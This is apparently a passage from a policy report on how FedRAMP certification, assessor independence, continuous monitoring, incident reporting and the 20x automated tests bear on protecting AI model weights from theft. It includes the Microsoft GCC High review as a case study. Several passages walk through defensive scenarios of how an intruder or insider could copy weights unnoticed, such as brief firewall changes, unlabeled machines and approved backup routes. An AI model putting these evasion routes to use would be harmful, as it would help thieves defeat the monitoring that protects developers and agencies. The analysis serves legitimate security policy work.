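If two of a provider's 200 machines are badly configured, a random sample of 60 has a 49% chance of missing both. Sampling works well for common faults, but a thief may need only one badly configured machine. An automated check of all 200 would find both if it looked for the right setting. FedRAMP says many modern services are automated enough not to need sampling.

A Rev5 certification requires an assessment of some controls every year, but a provider can spread assessments of the rest over three years. The table sorts the Class D controls most relevant to weight theft.

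| Purpose | At least once a year | At least once every three years |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting accounts | IA-2(1) and IA-2(2), multi-factor login; AC-2(12), atypical use | None of those discussed earlier |
| Limiting access | AC-6, least privilege; AC-6(3), network access to privileged commands | AC-5, separation of duties; AC-6(7), review of privileges |
| Encrypting stored weights | SC-28, protection at rest; SC-12, key management | SC-28(1), encryption at rest |
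| Stopping copying | SC-7(5), blocking traffic by default | SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration; AC-20(2), portable storage |
| Detecting theft | SI-4(10), encrypted communications; SI-4(20), privileged users | SI-4(18), covert exfiltration |
| Dealing with insiders | IR-4(6), insider incidents | AT-2(2), insider threat training |
| Securing supplies | None | SR-3, supply chain processes; SR-9, tamper protection |

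The two controls that deal most directly with exfiltration, SC-7(10) and SI-4(18), are both on the slower schedule. A developer could pass a test of them, rebuild its network a month later and wait almost three years for the next test. An AI company may replace its models and much of its equipment in that time.

The gap may be smaller in practice. FedRAMP recommends testing every control each year and requires retesting any control with a negative finding at the next assessment. For Class C and Class D providers, the yearly assessment must also include red team exercises, and a good red team might try to extract data. Providers with a 20x certification have no three-year schedule, because each yearly assessment must include every Key Security Indicator.

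### How a firm becomes an assessor

A firm needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) before FedRAMP will recognize it as an assessor. According to a FedRAMP help page, A2LA examines the firm against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection organizations, and against FedRAMP's own knowledge requirements. A2LA then makes a recommendation to FedRAMP, which decides whether to recognize the firm.

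The firm has to pass a review by A2LA every year and a full reassessment every two years. Under the recognition rules FedRAMP (2026) issued in June, a firm has 75 days to fix any problems A2LA finds. If it takes longer, FedRAMP marks it as "In Remediation" in the Marketplace and requires a corrective action plan. To keep its recognition, a firm must also complete at least two assessments every two years.

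FedRAMP requires assessors to produce assessments "not influenced by provider demands". The most concrete rule behind that standard is that a firm that has consulted on a service can't assess it for the next two years, unless FedRAMP has published an exception. The ban applies only to that service, so a firm could apparently advise a developer on its commercial product while assessing its government product. The recognition rules don't require a developer to change assessors after a certain number of years.

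Assessors can still give advice during an assessment if it isn't likely to compromise their objectivity. An assessor might point out that a log leaves out some accounts and suggest a better way to record them. FedRAMP doesn't let assessors tell a client that a particular change will earn a pass. Allowing advice is sensible, because someone who finds a weakness should be able to explain how to fix it. But the same firm may return the next year to test a fix that it suggested.

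Assessors must report any foreign ownership, control or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. A2LA attributes this requirement to the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The requirement may matter more for weight security than the rules on advice, because an assessor learns where a service is weak, and an intelligence agency with influence over the assessor could use that knowledge to plan a theft.

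### Microsoft's GCC High

The best-documented case of what can go wrong is Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its office software for sensitive government work. In March 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica published an account of the case based on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The case involves agencies' emails and documents, not model weights, but the same kinds of firms assess AI services.

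The Justice Department authorized Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's own staff had reviewed it. When the package reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers found that important material was missing. They asked for data flow diagrams showing how information moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said the request was too challenging, so the reviewers suggested starting with just the email platform, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption began and ended.

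Coalfire and then Kratos assessed Microsoft's GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. They used a confidential channel that FedRAMP had encouraged for concerns that assessors did not want to raise with clients or put in official reports. Kratos still recommended GCC High in its official assessment. FedRAMP later decided that Kratos should be pushing Microsoft harder and put the firm on a corrective action plan.

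The exchange with Microsoft lasted for years. In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review after 480 hours of staff time and 18 technical sessions. He told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted authorization. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of the Justice Department and the assessor. The department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, supported him.

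FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in summer 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument about diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence, but it got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High. It found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. An internal summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

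FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. Agencies could use the product during the review, and it had spread across the government and the defense industry. The reviewers wrote that refusing authorization would affect the agencies already using it, and that authorizing it with continued oversight was a "better value". FedRAMP attached a report warning agencies that the product had deficiencies and unknown risks, and urged them to review the package carefully.

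The companies and the government dispute parts of this account or defend the outcome:

- Microsoft acknowledges the long disagreement but says it provided comprehensive documentation. Bergin told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, so something was always missing. Microsoft also says it never received the critical feedback in the internal summary.
- Kratos "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were not a back channel. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors extra training.
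- Coalfire declined to answer written questions.
- The General Services Administration didn't answer questions about GCC High. It said that FedRAMP has since strengthened its governance and that an assessor with concerns should record them as formal findings.

In Microsoft's fullest public reply, *Built on Trust*, vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review of GCC High "comprehensive and exhaustive". He presented the long exchanges as normal for a large, changing service. He also pointed out that agencies' chief information officers can request the full package, and that the authorization included plans for fixing the remaining problems.

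The review is hard to describe as "exhaustive" when the final team examined only two services. Bergin's complaint about the missing standard is more persuasive, but FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and FedRAMP staff told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. A similar dispute could happen again, because under the 2026 rules FedRAMP specifies what information it needs but no longer provides templates.

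The claim about what Coalfire and Kratos said privately is weaker evidence than the rest because it comes from one unnamed former reviewer. But Kratos doesn't dispute that FedRAMP gave it a corrective action plan, and the private admissions aren't the only evidence of the failure. The assessor recommended the service, while two separate FedRAMP teams concluded that they couldn't see enough of it to judge its security.

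The Justice Department later learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft had used engineers based in China to service its cloud systems, including GCC High. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, although the company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. A security plan and its assessment can leave out who maintains a service, so they may not account for every insider who could reach a model's weights.

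The case also suggests that early use can weaken a later review. Agencies were using Grok before xAI had a FedRAMP accreditation. If many agencies come to depend on Grok, FedRAMP could face the same problem, that refusing an application would disrupt the agencies it serves.

### The conflict of interest

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) includes how assessors are paid among the lessons from the cloud that agencies should apply when they adopt AI. The developer hires the assessor and can hire a different one next time. It wants to be certified soon, and a negative finding could delay that. An overly generous assessment would hurt the agencies, but they don't choose or pay the assessor.

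The General Services Administration told ProPublica that having providers pay their assessors doesn't create an inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. That is true of some auditors, and auditing firms in many industries are paid by the companies they audit. But FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to report concerns confidentially, which it wouldn't have needed to do if it had expected them to put everything in their official reports.

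Accreditation is meant to address the problem. FedRAMP's older document *3PAO Obligations and Performance Standards* described A2LA accreditation as ensuring that assessors had the necessary quality and independence. A2LA can check a firm's procedures, staff qualifications and records, but it is less likely to notice that an assessor accepted a vague answer from an important client unless it repeats part of the assessment.

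Government reviewers could notice that, as they did with GCC High. On the program path, they will also hear from the assessor directly. But the client takes part in the same review, so the assessor may be as reluctant to voice doubts there as in a report. FedRAMP is also small. By March 2026 it had roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade, according to ProPublica. Former FedRAMP workers described the program as little more than a rubber stamp. Agencies do their own reviews, but many lack the staff to do them thoroughly.

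FedRAMP can also revoke the recognition of a firm that performs badly. LexBlog's *Reassessed FedRAMP Releases Revised Obligations and Standards for Cybersecurity Assessors* (2023) describes earlier rules that let FedRAMP demand corrective action and revoke a firm's status for significant deficiencies. The 2026 rules add that a firm can't regain its recognition after a second revocation.

The threat of losing FedRAMP recognition deters a firm more when that recognition is worth more to it. Suppose a client is worth $500,000 in profit, and a harsh assessment has a 20% chance of driving it away. The firm then expects to lose $100,000 by being honest. If its recognition is worth $10 million, a 1% chance of losing it because of a lenient assessment would cancel the gain from leniency. If the recognition is worth $1 million, that chance would have to be 10%. These figures are invented, but they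 suggest that FedRAMP doesn't have to revoke recognition often to influence large firms. It would need to watch small firms, and those with one dominant client, more closely.

The corrective action plan for Kratos is evidence that FedRAMP does sanction assessors. The sanction was fairly mild, though, and ProPublica reports no consequence beyond the extra training. The General Services Administration's rules also allow revocation, but that would deter a firm only if it believed FedRAMP would use it against a company that had assessed an important product.

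Prosecution is a more serious threat, at least for deliberate deception. The Justice Department announced in 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. In December 2025 it announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. Prosecutors allege that she hid a cloud platform's deficiencies from its outside assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. The government didn't charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

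The assessors in that case were allegedly deceived, so it is weak evidence of whether an assessor would be held liable for being too lenient. ProPublica found no public sign of a case against anyone involved in authorizing GCC High. An assessor that makes a poor judgment in good faith would also be much harder to prosecute than someone who staged a false demonstration. The alleged deception does point to a risk in any assessment, because even a fully independent assessor depends on the developer's staff to show it the real system.

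Agency officials can have conflicts of interest too. Rogers had received praise for moving the Justice Department to the cloud, and she could have been blamed if GCC High had suffered a serious breach without FedRAMP's approval. Microsoft hired her in 2025. Microsoft says the job was unrelated to her decisions and that both the company and Rogers followed all ethical rules.

Defense contractors face a similar arrangement under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Those that need an outside assessment hire a certified third-party assessment organization (C3PAO), which gets its status from a private body, the Cyber AB. The contractor pays the C3PAO, so the same argument about incentives applies. The GCC High case also affected defense contractors, because the Pentagon required the cloud products they used to meet FedRAMP standards. Some that had bought GCC High worried during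 the long review that they were out of compliance.

### Whether assessors could judge the protection of weights

An assessor could be completely independent and still not know how to examine an AI developer. To judge whether a developer protects its weights, an assessor would need to understand:

- how copies of a model move between training, research and the machines that serve customers;
- how the machines hold the weights in memory while they answer requests, and who can read that memory;
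- how someone could disguise a very large transfer, for example by splitting it among many machines or hiding it in ordinary traffic;
- how state attackers recruit employees and tamper with equipment.

FedRAMP's requirements for assessors are much more general. A2LA sets out the roles and qualifications in the document R311, and FedRAMP proposed changes to it in a request for comment, RFC-0002. Under the proposal, each assessment would need a senior assessor with at least five years of experience and two professional certificates, and a penetration tester with two years of experience and one certificate. The accepted certificates cover security management, auditing, cloud services and penetration testing, and none is specific to AI.

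Senior and junior assessors already had to pass a technical exercise at the Baltimore Cyber Range, a training facility, and FedRAMP proposed one for penetration testers as well. The tester would examine a small network of Windows and Linux machines and a router, find faults and match them to five NIST controls. This is a reasonable test of basic skill, but it wouldn't show whether someone could assess a cluster of thousands of AI chips.

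The proposed training covers system diagrams, encryption, multi-factor login and how to interpret NIST's controls. Penetration testers would also study six routes of attack, including attacks from outside the company and by one customer on another. Judging by their names, none of the six starts with an employee who already has access to the system. AI models and their weights do not appear in the training topics or the routes of attack.

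Some of this knowledge would still be useful. An assessor who can trace an agency's documents through a service should be able to learn to trace a model file. Weak logins and misconfigured storage also expose weights just as they expose other data. An experienced firm may employ AI specialists, even though FedRAMP doesn't require them. The more serious gap is probably in less familiar areas, such as chip memory and covert transfers.

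In the proposal, FedRAMP also complained of persistent problems with the quality of assessors' documents and the accuracy and completeness of their tests, which had led to repeated submissions. Assessors complained about the cost of training junior staff. As a solution, FedRAMP proposed defining the training topics more closely, while cutting the annual training minimum from 32 hours to 24 and no longer requiring certificates for junior assessors.

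A developer could get better evidence about its weights within the existing process by hiring an assessor with AI specialists and having the yearly red team try to copy a model-sized file out of the service. The findings would then provide some evidence of how well the weights on those machines are protected. FedRAMP doesn't require the developer to set that target, so a customer would have to read the assessment summary to find out whether it had.

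## Continuous monitoring, model updates and incident reports

An independent assessor normally returns only once a year. Between visits, agencies depend on the developer's own reports. A certified developer must keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them, send regular reports, and announce important changes and incidents. These duties apply to the assessed system, so they cover only the copies of the weights inside it.

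### From monthly scans to the 2026 rules

Most Rev5 providers still follow an older routine of scanning their machines once a month for known software flaws and sending agencies the results. RegScale, a compliance software company, says a typical program deals with high-risk flaws within 30 days.

On June 10, 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) directed agencies to fix flaws according to risk, giving priority to those that attackers can reach or are already using. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans "insufficient". It moved up the start of its new vulnerability rules from June 2027 to December 7, 2026.

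Under the new rules, a provider must look for every kind of weakness, not only software flaws, and rate each one from N0 to N5 by its likely effect on agencies. The repair deadline depends on that rating, the certification class, and whether an attacker could exploit the weakness and reach it from the internet.

The table shows roughly how long a flaw with the worst rating could stay open if the provider kept to each schedule. The figures are for a flaw that an attacker could exploit over the internet, on a machine whose settings change often. Those for Classes C and D come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026).

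| Stage | Older routine | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Up to 30 days | 14 days | 7 days |
| Rating it | No separate period | 5 days | 2 days |
| Repairing it or reducing its rating | 30 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| Total | About 60 days | 21 days | 9.5 days |

A thief could copy a terabyte in about two hours at 1 Gbit/s, so even 9.5 days leaves enough time for a theft. But a shorter period gives fewer attackers the chance to find the flaw.

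The periods for Classes C and D are recommendations. A provider that misses a repair date must report the weakness as overdue, and after 192 days must reclassify it as accepted. The binding minimum is looser. A Rev5 provider at Class C or D must check at least monthly that its machines are in the documented state, while a 20x provider at Class C must do so every three days. OpenAI's 20x service will therefore have a stricter minimum for these checks than the Class D version of Bedrock, although AWS may well check more often than required.

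The schedule gives little protection against a weakness that endangers only the weights, because such a weakness could rate N0 or N1 and repair deadlines start at N2. FedRAMP lets providers deal with anything lower during routine work "as determined necessary by the provider". Agencies might not read about the weakness either, because FedRAMP generally recommends that they review overdue and accepted vulnerabilities only if the rating is above N2. A weakness that also exposed an agency's text would get a higher rating and an earlier deadline.

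According to the assessment firm Coalfire, critics of the new rules warn that providers may rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. Providers also have some control over their own deadlines because they assign the ratings.

### Reports, reviews and binding dates

Providers must report on their vulnerability work at least monthly. Every three months, they also owe agencies Ongoing Certification Report. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) lists what it must summarize:

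- changes to the certification data, and those planned for the next three months;
- accepted vulnerabilities and the most serious kind of system changes;
- new advice on using the service securely;
- all the agencies that use the service directly;
- reportable incidents and the lessons from them, or a statement that none occurred.

A provider can discuss the report with its agency customers at a live quarterly review, which is optional for Class A. FedRAMP expects participants in the 20x pilot, including OpenAI and Google, to use their quarterly meetings to show progress toward meeting the full rules.

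The dates below apply to services that are already certified. They come from the individual rulesets, FedRAMP's 20x timetable and the summary by Davis Wright Tremaine, which also describes the earlier duties.

| Duty | Older routine | 2026 rules | Binding from | Grace period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing weaknesses | Monthly scans | Schedule based on class and risk | December 7, 2026 | March 7, 2027 |
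| Regular reports | Mainly scan results | Full report every three months | January 1, 2027 | 20x: first independent assessment started after January 1, 2027 |
| Significant changes | Notice 30 days before any such change | Notice depends on the type of change | January 1, 2027 | 20x: as above; Rev5: June 1, 2027 |
| Incidents | Report within one hour | 15 minutes to one business day for the first report | January 1, 2027 | 20x: as above; Rev5: June 1, 2027 |
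| Independent assessment | Yearly, with a rotating selection of controls | Yearly, with all Key Security Indicators (20x) or listed controls (Rev5) | January 1, 2027 | First independent assessment started after January 1, 2027 |

Since July 4, 2026, new 20x certifications have had to meet all of these rules except the first. A provider that misses the December date can keep its certification until March 7 under a corrective action plan, but FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After March 7, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any service that still doesn't follow the vulnerability rules.

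### Replacing the model in a government product

Suppose a developer replaces the model in its government assistant with a more capable one. The new model runs on the same machines and agencies use it for the same work. The developer first has to decide whether this is a significant change, meaning one that is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. If it is, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) provides four categories:

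| Category | Example for an AI service | Who learns of it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Adding machines to meet demand | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing agency data to new services | FedRAMP and agency customers, within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Starting to train on agency data, or moving to another cloud host | The same parties, 30 and 10 business days before the change, then within 5 business days after finishing it and after verifying it |
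| Class change | Moving from Class C to Class D | A new assessment is necessary |

The replacement is most likely adaptive, because it closely matches FedRAMP's example. It would be transformative if the new model handled agency data differently, for instance by sending parts of a document to an outside search company. If the developer made only small weekly updates to the same model, it might argue that they were routine and send no notice.

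For an adaptive change, agencies could be using the new model for two weeks before the formal notice arrives, though the developer would probably have advertised the model by then. The notice must explain the reason for the change, the choice of category, the effect on customers and any new risks. It must also include a copy of the business or security impact analysis and the name of the person who approved the change.

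Nobody outside the company has to re-examine how it guards the new weights. The company should verify that the service still works and has secure settings. FedRAMP recommends an assessor's review before some transformative changes but not before adaptive ones. FedRAMP can ask for the company's records of how it categorized the change, and can require advance approval of changes as part of a corrective action plan. Otherwise, the next outside check is the yearly assessment, and a Rev5 assessor may not test the exfiltration controls that year.

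The category depends on what happens to agency data, not on how capable or valuable the new model is. Theft of the weights could do far more harm after the replacement, even if the storage, the list of engineers with access and the developer's duties to FedRAMP stayed the same.

Some changes to how weights are protected are even less visible. FedRAMP gives updating firewall rules as an example of a routine change, so a developer could open a new route out of its weight storage without telling anyone. It would still have to correct its security decision record if the record no longer matched the system, because FedRAMP treats an out-of-date entry as a vulnerability. But if the developer moved to another cloud host, agencies would get about six weeks' notice that another company would hold a copy of the model.

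FedRAMP wants fewer delays because they keep new technology from agencies. In February, FedRAMP (2026) set a goal of moving most Rev5 providers to the new process by the end of the year. An earlier version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, told agency officials to consider the risk of unapproved changes when they authorize a service. This is a reasonable trade for agencies that want current models. The older 30-day notice gave them more warning, but neither process required anyone to inspect the weights.

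### Reportable incidents

FedRAMP uses federal law's definition of an incident, which includes any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. The theft of model weights clearly meets this definition.

The developer has to report an incident to FedRAMP only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The older rules also covered potential losses, so the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new wording probably reduces the number of reportable incidents. Outages no longer count, and providers publish them on a separate status page for customers.

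The deadlines depend on the class and on a rating from N1 to N5. N3 means that the incident probably disrupts one agency's use or exposes large amounts of its data. N5 means that it probably does debilitating harm to more than one agency. These are the final deadlines in FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*:

| Class | Rating | First report | Updates | Final report after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
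| A and B | N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| A and B | N1 and N2 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 3 business days |
| C | N3 to N5 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| C | N2 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| C | N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| D | N3 to N5 | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| D | N2 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| D | N1 | 1 hour | 24 hours | 24 hours |

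For Class A, the first report and the updates are only recommended. A provider that doesn't rate an incident must treat it as N5.

The 15-minute deadline is less strict than it sounds because it runs only from when the provider decides that the incident is reportable. The provider must decide "promptly", which FedRAMP defines as without unnecessary delay, but investigating whether an intruder read agency files could take days.

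Providers' past conduct is another reason for caution. When FedRAMP announced the new procedures, it said that most cloud providers "were not properly following" the old ones. FedRAMP must now review providers' practices periodically, including when they fail to report, and can revoke a certification if a provider doesn't correct its procedures within three months.

### Two thefts of the same model

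In the first case, an intruder copies the weights from a research cluster that holds no agency data and has no connection to the government service. The developer doesn't have to report the theft to FedRAMP, and it could truthfully state in its next quarterly report that no reportable incidents had occurred.

There are two arguments for reporting it anyway. The first is that the thief could study the stolen model for ways to manipulate the government assistant, though a developer could reasonably conclude that this wasn't likely to harm agency data. The second applies if the intruder got in by taking over a login system that also controls the government service. Agency data might well be at risk then, and the developer would have to report the incident unless it could show otherwise.

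In the second case, the intruder copies the weights from the government environment through an administrator account that can also read agency data. The developer should report this theft, because someone with no right to the data could have read it. FedRAMP tells providers to treat an unknown effect on customers as debilitating until they can prove otherwise. If several agencies use the service, the incident would start at N5. A Class D provider would then have to submit a first report within 15 minutes of evaluating the incident, and a Class C provider within an hour.

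Later updates must include the root cause and the intruder's observed activity if the developer knows them, so agencies would probably learn that the weights had been taken. But the rating would still depend on the agencies' data. If reliable logs showed that the intruder had opened only the model files, the developer could lower the rating or argue that the incident had never been reportable.

Good security can therefore make a theft of weights less likely to be reported to FedRAMP. A careful developer might manage the weights through separate accounts that have no access to agency data. An intruder who took over one of those accounts could steal the weights from inside the certified service without causing a reportable incident.

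Other parts of government might still hear about a theft. FedRAMP's earlier *Incident Communications Procedures* required providers to report certain types of attack to CISA within an hour. Sheppard Mullin's *Leveling Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the April proposal, describes a continuing duty to notify CISA if an incident affects federal customer data. The final incident rules list only FedRAMP, agencies and the provider's document-sharing site as recipients, but other laws or contracts may require further reports.

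### Emergency messages that didn't arrive

Monitoring also depends on providers receiving warnings from the government. FedRAMP sent cloud providers messages about CISA's Emergency Directive 25-03, which dealt with the possible compromise of Cisco network devices. According to FedRAMP, the messages "systematically failed" to arrive because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems.

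FedRAMP responded with a new rule in late 2025, which became mandatory on January 5, 2026. Each provider must keep an email address that receives FedRAMP's messages without making the sender solve a puzzle or log in to a portal. The provider must also route emergency messages to a senior security official and complete the required actions by the stated deadline. FedRAMP tests the addresses every quarter.

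In the July 2026 test, the first after the grace period, 652 services responded and 10 did not. FedRAMP named the 10, seven at Class C and three at Class B, and gave them until August 4 to submit a corrective action plan or lose their certification. None of the AI services discussed here was among the 10.

The original failure is evidence against relying too much on certification, since these providers had all passed assessments and still couldn't receive an urgent warning. A response rate of about 99% suggests that FedRAMP can get providers to do something specific when it tests them regularly and threatens to remove those that fail. But answering an email is much easier than preventing theft, and providers knew the tests would come every quarter.

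### Who can see the monitoring data

Some of the monitoring data could help a reader judge how well a developer protects the weights in its government service:

- The list of accepted vulnerabilities could reveal a lasting gap, such as weak limits on outgoing data, and must explain why the developer accepted it.
- The monthly reports show how quickly the developer repairs weaknesses. Slow repairs would be a bad sign for the weights on the same machines.
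- Change notices can reveal when a new model arrives or another company receives a copy. Providers must keep 12 months of them available.
- Incident reports may identify stolen accounts and failed safeguards that also protected the weights.

The developer must give FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service access to these reports, but detailed incident reports go first to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. The developer can also share the data with assessors and consultants. FedRAMP encourages, but doesn't require, providers to share it with potential agency customers. A developer that refuses an agency's request for access must tell FedRAMP within five business days.

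Even an agency with full access may not get much detail, because providers must leave out information that would help an attacker. The most useful evidence would be logs of who opened the weight files and how much data left the storage. FedRAMP doesn't require providers to include those logs in their regular reports. An agency could try to get them through its contract, since FedRAMP notes that some contracts give the agency ownership of usage data.

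Researchers and the public have no right to any of these reports. They can see a description of the service, the name of its assessor and the date of its next quarterly report. FedRAMP also says that certification data is usually the provider's intellectual property and not federal information, which probably makes the data harder to obtain through a public records request.

When a model runs on an accredited host, the host issues the incident reports. An agency that uses Claude on Bedrock receives AWS's notices about AWS's systems. If someone stole the same weights from Anthropic's research cluster, AWS would have no incident to report.

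## FedRAMP 20x and the prioritization of AI services

OpenAI's own government service is certified through 20x, in which automated tests replace much of the written description that Rev5 requires. OpenAI writes and runs these tests, so agencies that use the service rely heavily on the company's own testing.

The General Services Administration announced 20x in March 2025. FedRAMP (2025) later said it had been "operating in crisis" in the months before the announcement. Its reviews took more than a year, sometimes almost two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A provider's package could run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), and the provider also needed an agency to sponsor it. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said many providers got stuck at the sponsorship step. Under 20x,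 providers apply directly to FedRAMP.

### How a 20x certification works

FedRAMP first proposed its Key Security Indicators in April 2025, in FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators* (2025). FedRAMP lists the NIST controls that relate to each indicator, but the provider chooses how to achieve the outcome. A certification then involves four steps:

1. The provider states how its service meets each indicator.
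2. The provider builds automated methods that keep testing whether the statement is true. FedRAMP requires at least two methods per indicator at Class C and at least four at Class D.
3. An independent assessor examines the tests. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* describes the assessor's task as analyzing and validating what the provider presents, and attesting to its quality and compliance.
4. FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service.

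The tests continue after certification. In its January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP described a 20x package as one that "always accurately reflects the service's current status", though that can be true only of what the tests measure.

Some indicators, such as whether the provider has staff and a budget for security, are hard to measure. In the first 20x pilot, for Low certifications, FedRAMP accepted a written statement as evidence for some indicators. In the second pilot, for Moderate certifications, it expected "truly automated and opinionated validation". A company could automate the budget test by comparing its security spending with a target every month, but this wouldn't show whether the money was spent well.

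### Testing one indicator

The indicator most relevant to weight theft is probably Restricting Network Traffic. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to persistently review its machines to ensure that they are "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic".

A developer has to turn this into something a program can test. Suppose its government service stores model weights on 40 machines. The developer decides that these machines may send data only to the machines that run the model. Every hour, a program does the following (this is an invented example, not any company's actual test):

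1. It gets a list from the cloud host of all the machines labeled "weight storage".
2. It reads the firewall settings of each machine on the list.
3. It compares the permitted destinations with those the developer has approved.
4. It records a pass or a failure for each machine and alerts an engineer to any failure.

One morning, an engineer who is moving files allows one machine to connect to any address and forgets to undo the change. The next run records 39 passes and one failure. A colleague gets the alert and restores the setting, and the following run records 40 passes. The developer has a dated record that the fault lasted less than two hours. Under a yearly assessment, the machine might have stayed open for months.

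For Class C, the developer needs a second method, such as having a storage machine try to contact an unapproved address each day and confirming that the attempt fails. This would test the network's actual behavior, so it might reveal a route that the firewall settings don't show.

The program also has to run often enough to catch brief changes. Suppose an intruder opens a route, copies a terabyte in 2.2 hours and then restores the original setting. An hourly check would catch the change. A check every three days, the minimum frequency for a 20x service at Class C, would have about a 3% chance of catching it (2.2 hours out of 72). Another indicator requires providers to log and monitor modifications to the service, so someone might still notice the change.

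On October 13, 2026, FedRAMP added SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, to the list of controls related to this indicator. Rev5 requires SC-7(10) only at Class D, so 20x now at least directs Class C providers toward it. But FedRAMP didn't change the indicator's wording, so a provider could probably still satisfy the indicator with tests like these, which don't measure how much data leaves.

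### What the tests can miss

The program checks only the machines on its list. If an engineer sets up five more storage machines and forgets to label them, the program will still report 40 passes out of 40. It will also skip the research cluster if the developer left it out of the assessment scope. An assessor might find the five unlabeled machines by comparing the list with the host's bill, but would have no reason to look for the cluster.

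The rule itself may also be too weak. Suppose the approved destinations include a public file storage service that the developer uses for backups. An intruder could open an account with the same service and send the weights to it. The firewall would be working as intended, so every test would pass.

The tests also wouldn't catch an employee who misuses valid access. An engineer whose job includes sending new models to the research team could copy the weights along an approved route and then steal them from the destination. Her account is genuine, the destination is approved and the settings are correct. A FedRAMP indicator requires providers to manage accounts and privileges securely through automation, which should remove her access if she changes jobs. While she still needs that access, the developer would have to notice that she was copying the files at an odd time or unusually often.

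Extra methods help most when they fail for different reasons. If each method catches 90% of faults and their failures are independent, two methods together miss 1% of faults and four miss 0.01%. But if all four start from the same incomplete list of machines, they will all miss the machines left off it. Class D doubles the number of methods, but an outsider would need to know how the methods differ to judge how much the extra ones add.

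Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x begins to take shape* found the nine draft indicators from 2025 reasonable in substance but warned that phrases such as "harden system configurations" were too ambiguous to assess consistently. Coalfire assesses providers, so unclear rules would make its work harder. But the final wording has the same problem, since "appropriately configured" leaves the developer to decide what is appropriate.

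### The fast track for AI services

FedRAMP was still running its first 20x pilot when it created a faster route for AI. On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritize conversational AI services designed for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, access based on a user's role, and real-time analytics;
- keep customers' data separate and protected;
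- show demand from at least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers;
- be available through the General Services Administration's main purchasing program;
- be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

None of the criteria covers how developers protect their own model weights. The criterion on data separation comes closest, because it requires the provider to guarantee that "model information" from training on a customer's data won't leave the customer's environment without permission. That guarantee would presumably cover weights fine-tuned on an agency's case files, but it wouldn't limit how many engineers could copy the underlying model.

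Priority services could apply outside the pilot's submission window and got extra help from FedRAMP before and after authorization. On September 2, 2025, FedRAMP listed ChatGPT as the first priority service. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November, in line with the two-month criterion. The government shut down from October 1 to mid-November, and FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says its staff couldn't meet with providers during that time. FedRAMP's Marketplace dates ChatGPT's certified status to January 9, 2026, which is presumably when it received the Low authorization.

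FedRAMP opened the second pilot, for Moderate, only to prioritized AI services, services that had passed the first pilot, and a few others that it considered a critical need (FedRAMP, 2026). It received 14 qualifying submissions and issued the first authorizations on March 6, 2026. OpenAI announced its own authorization on April 27 and said 20x made it unnecessary to choose "between speed and rigor".

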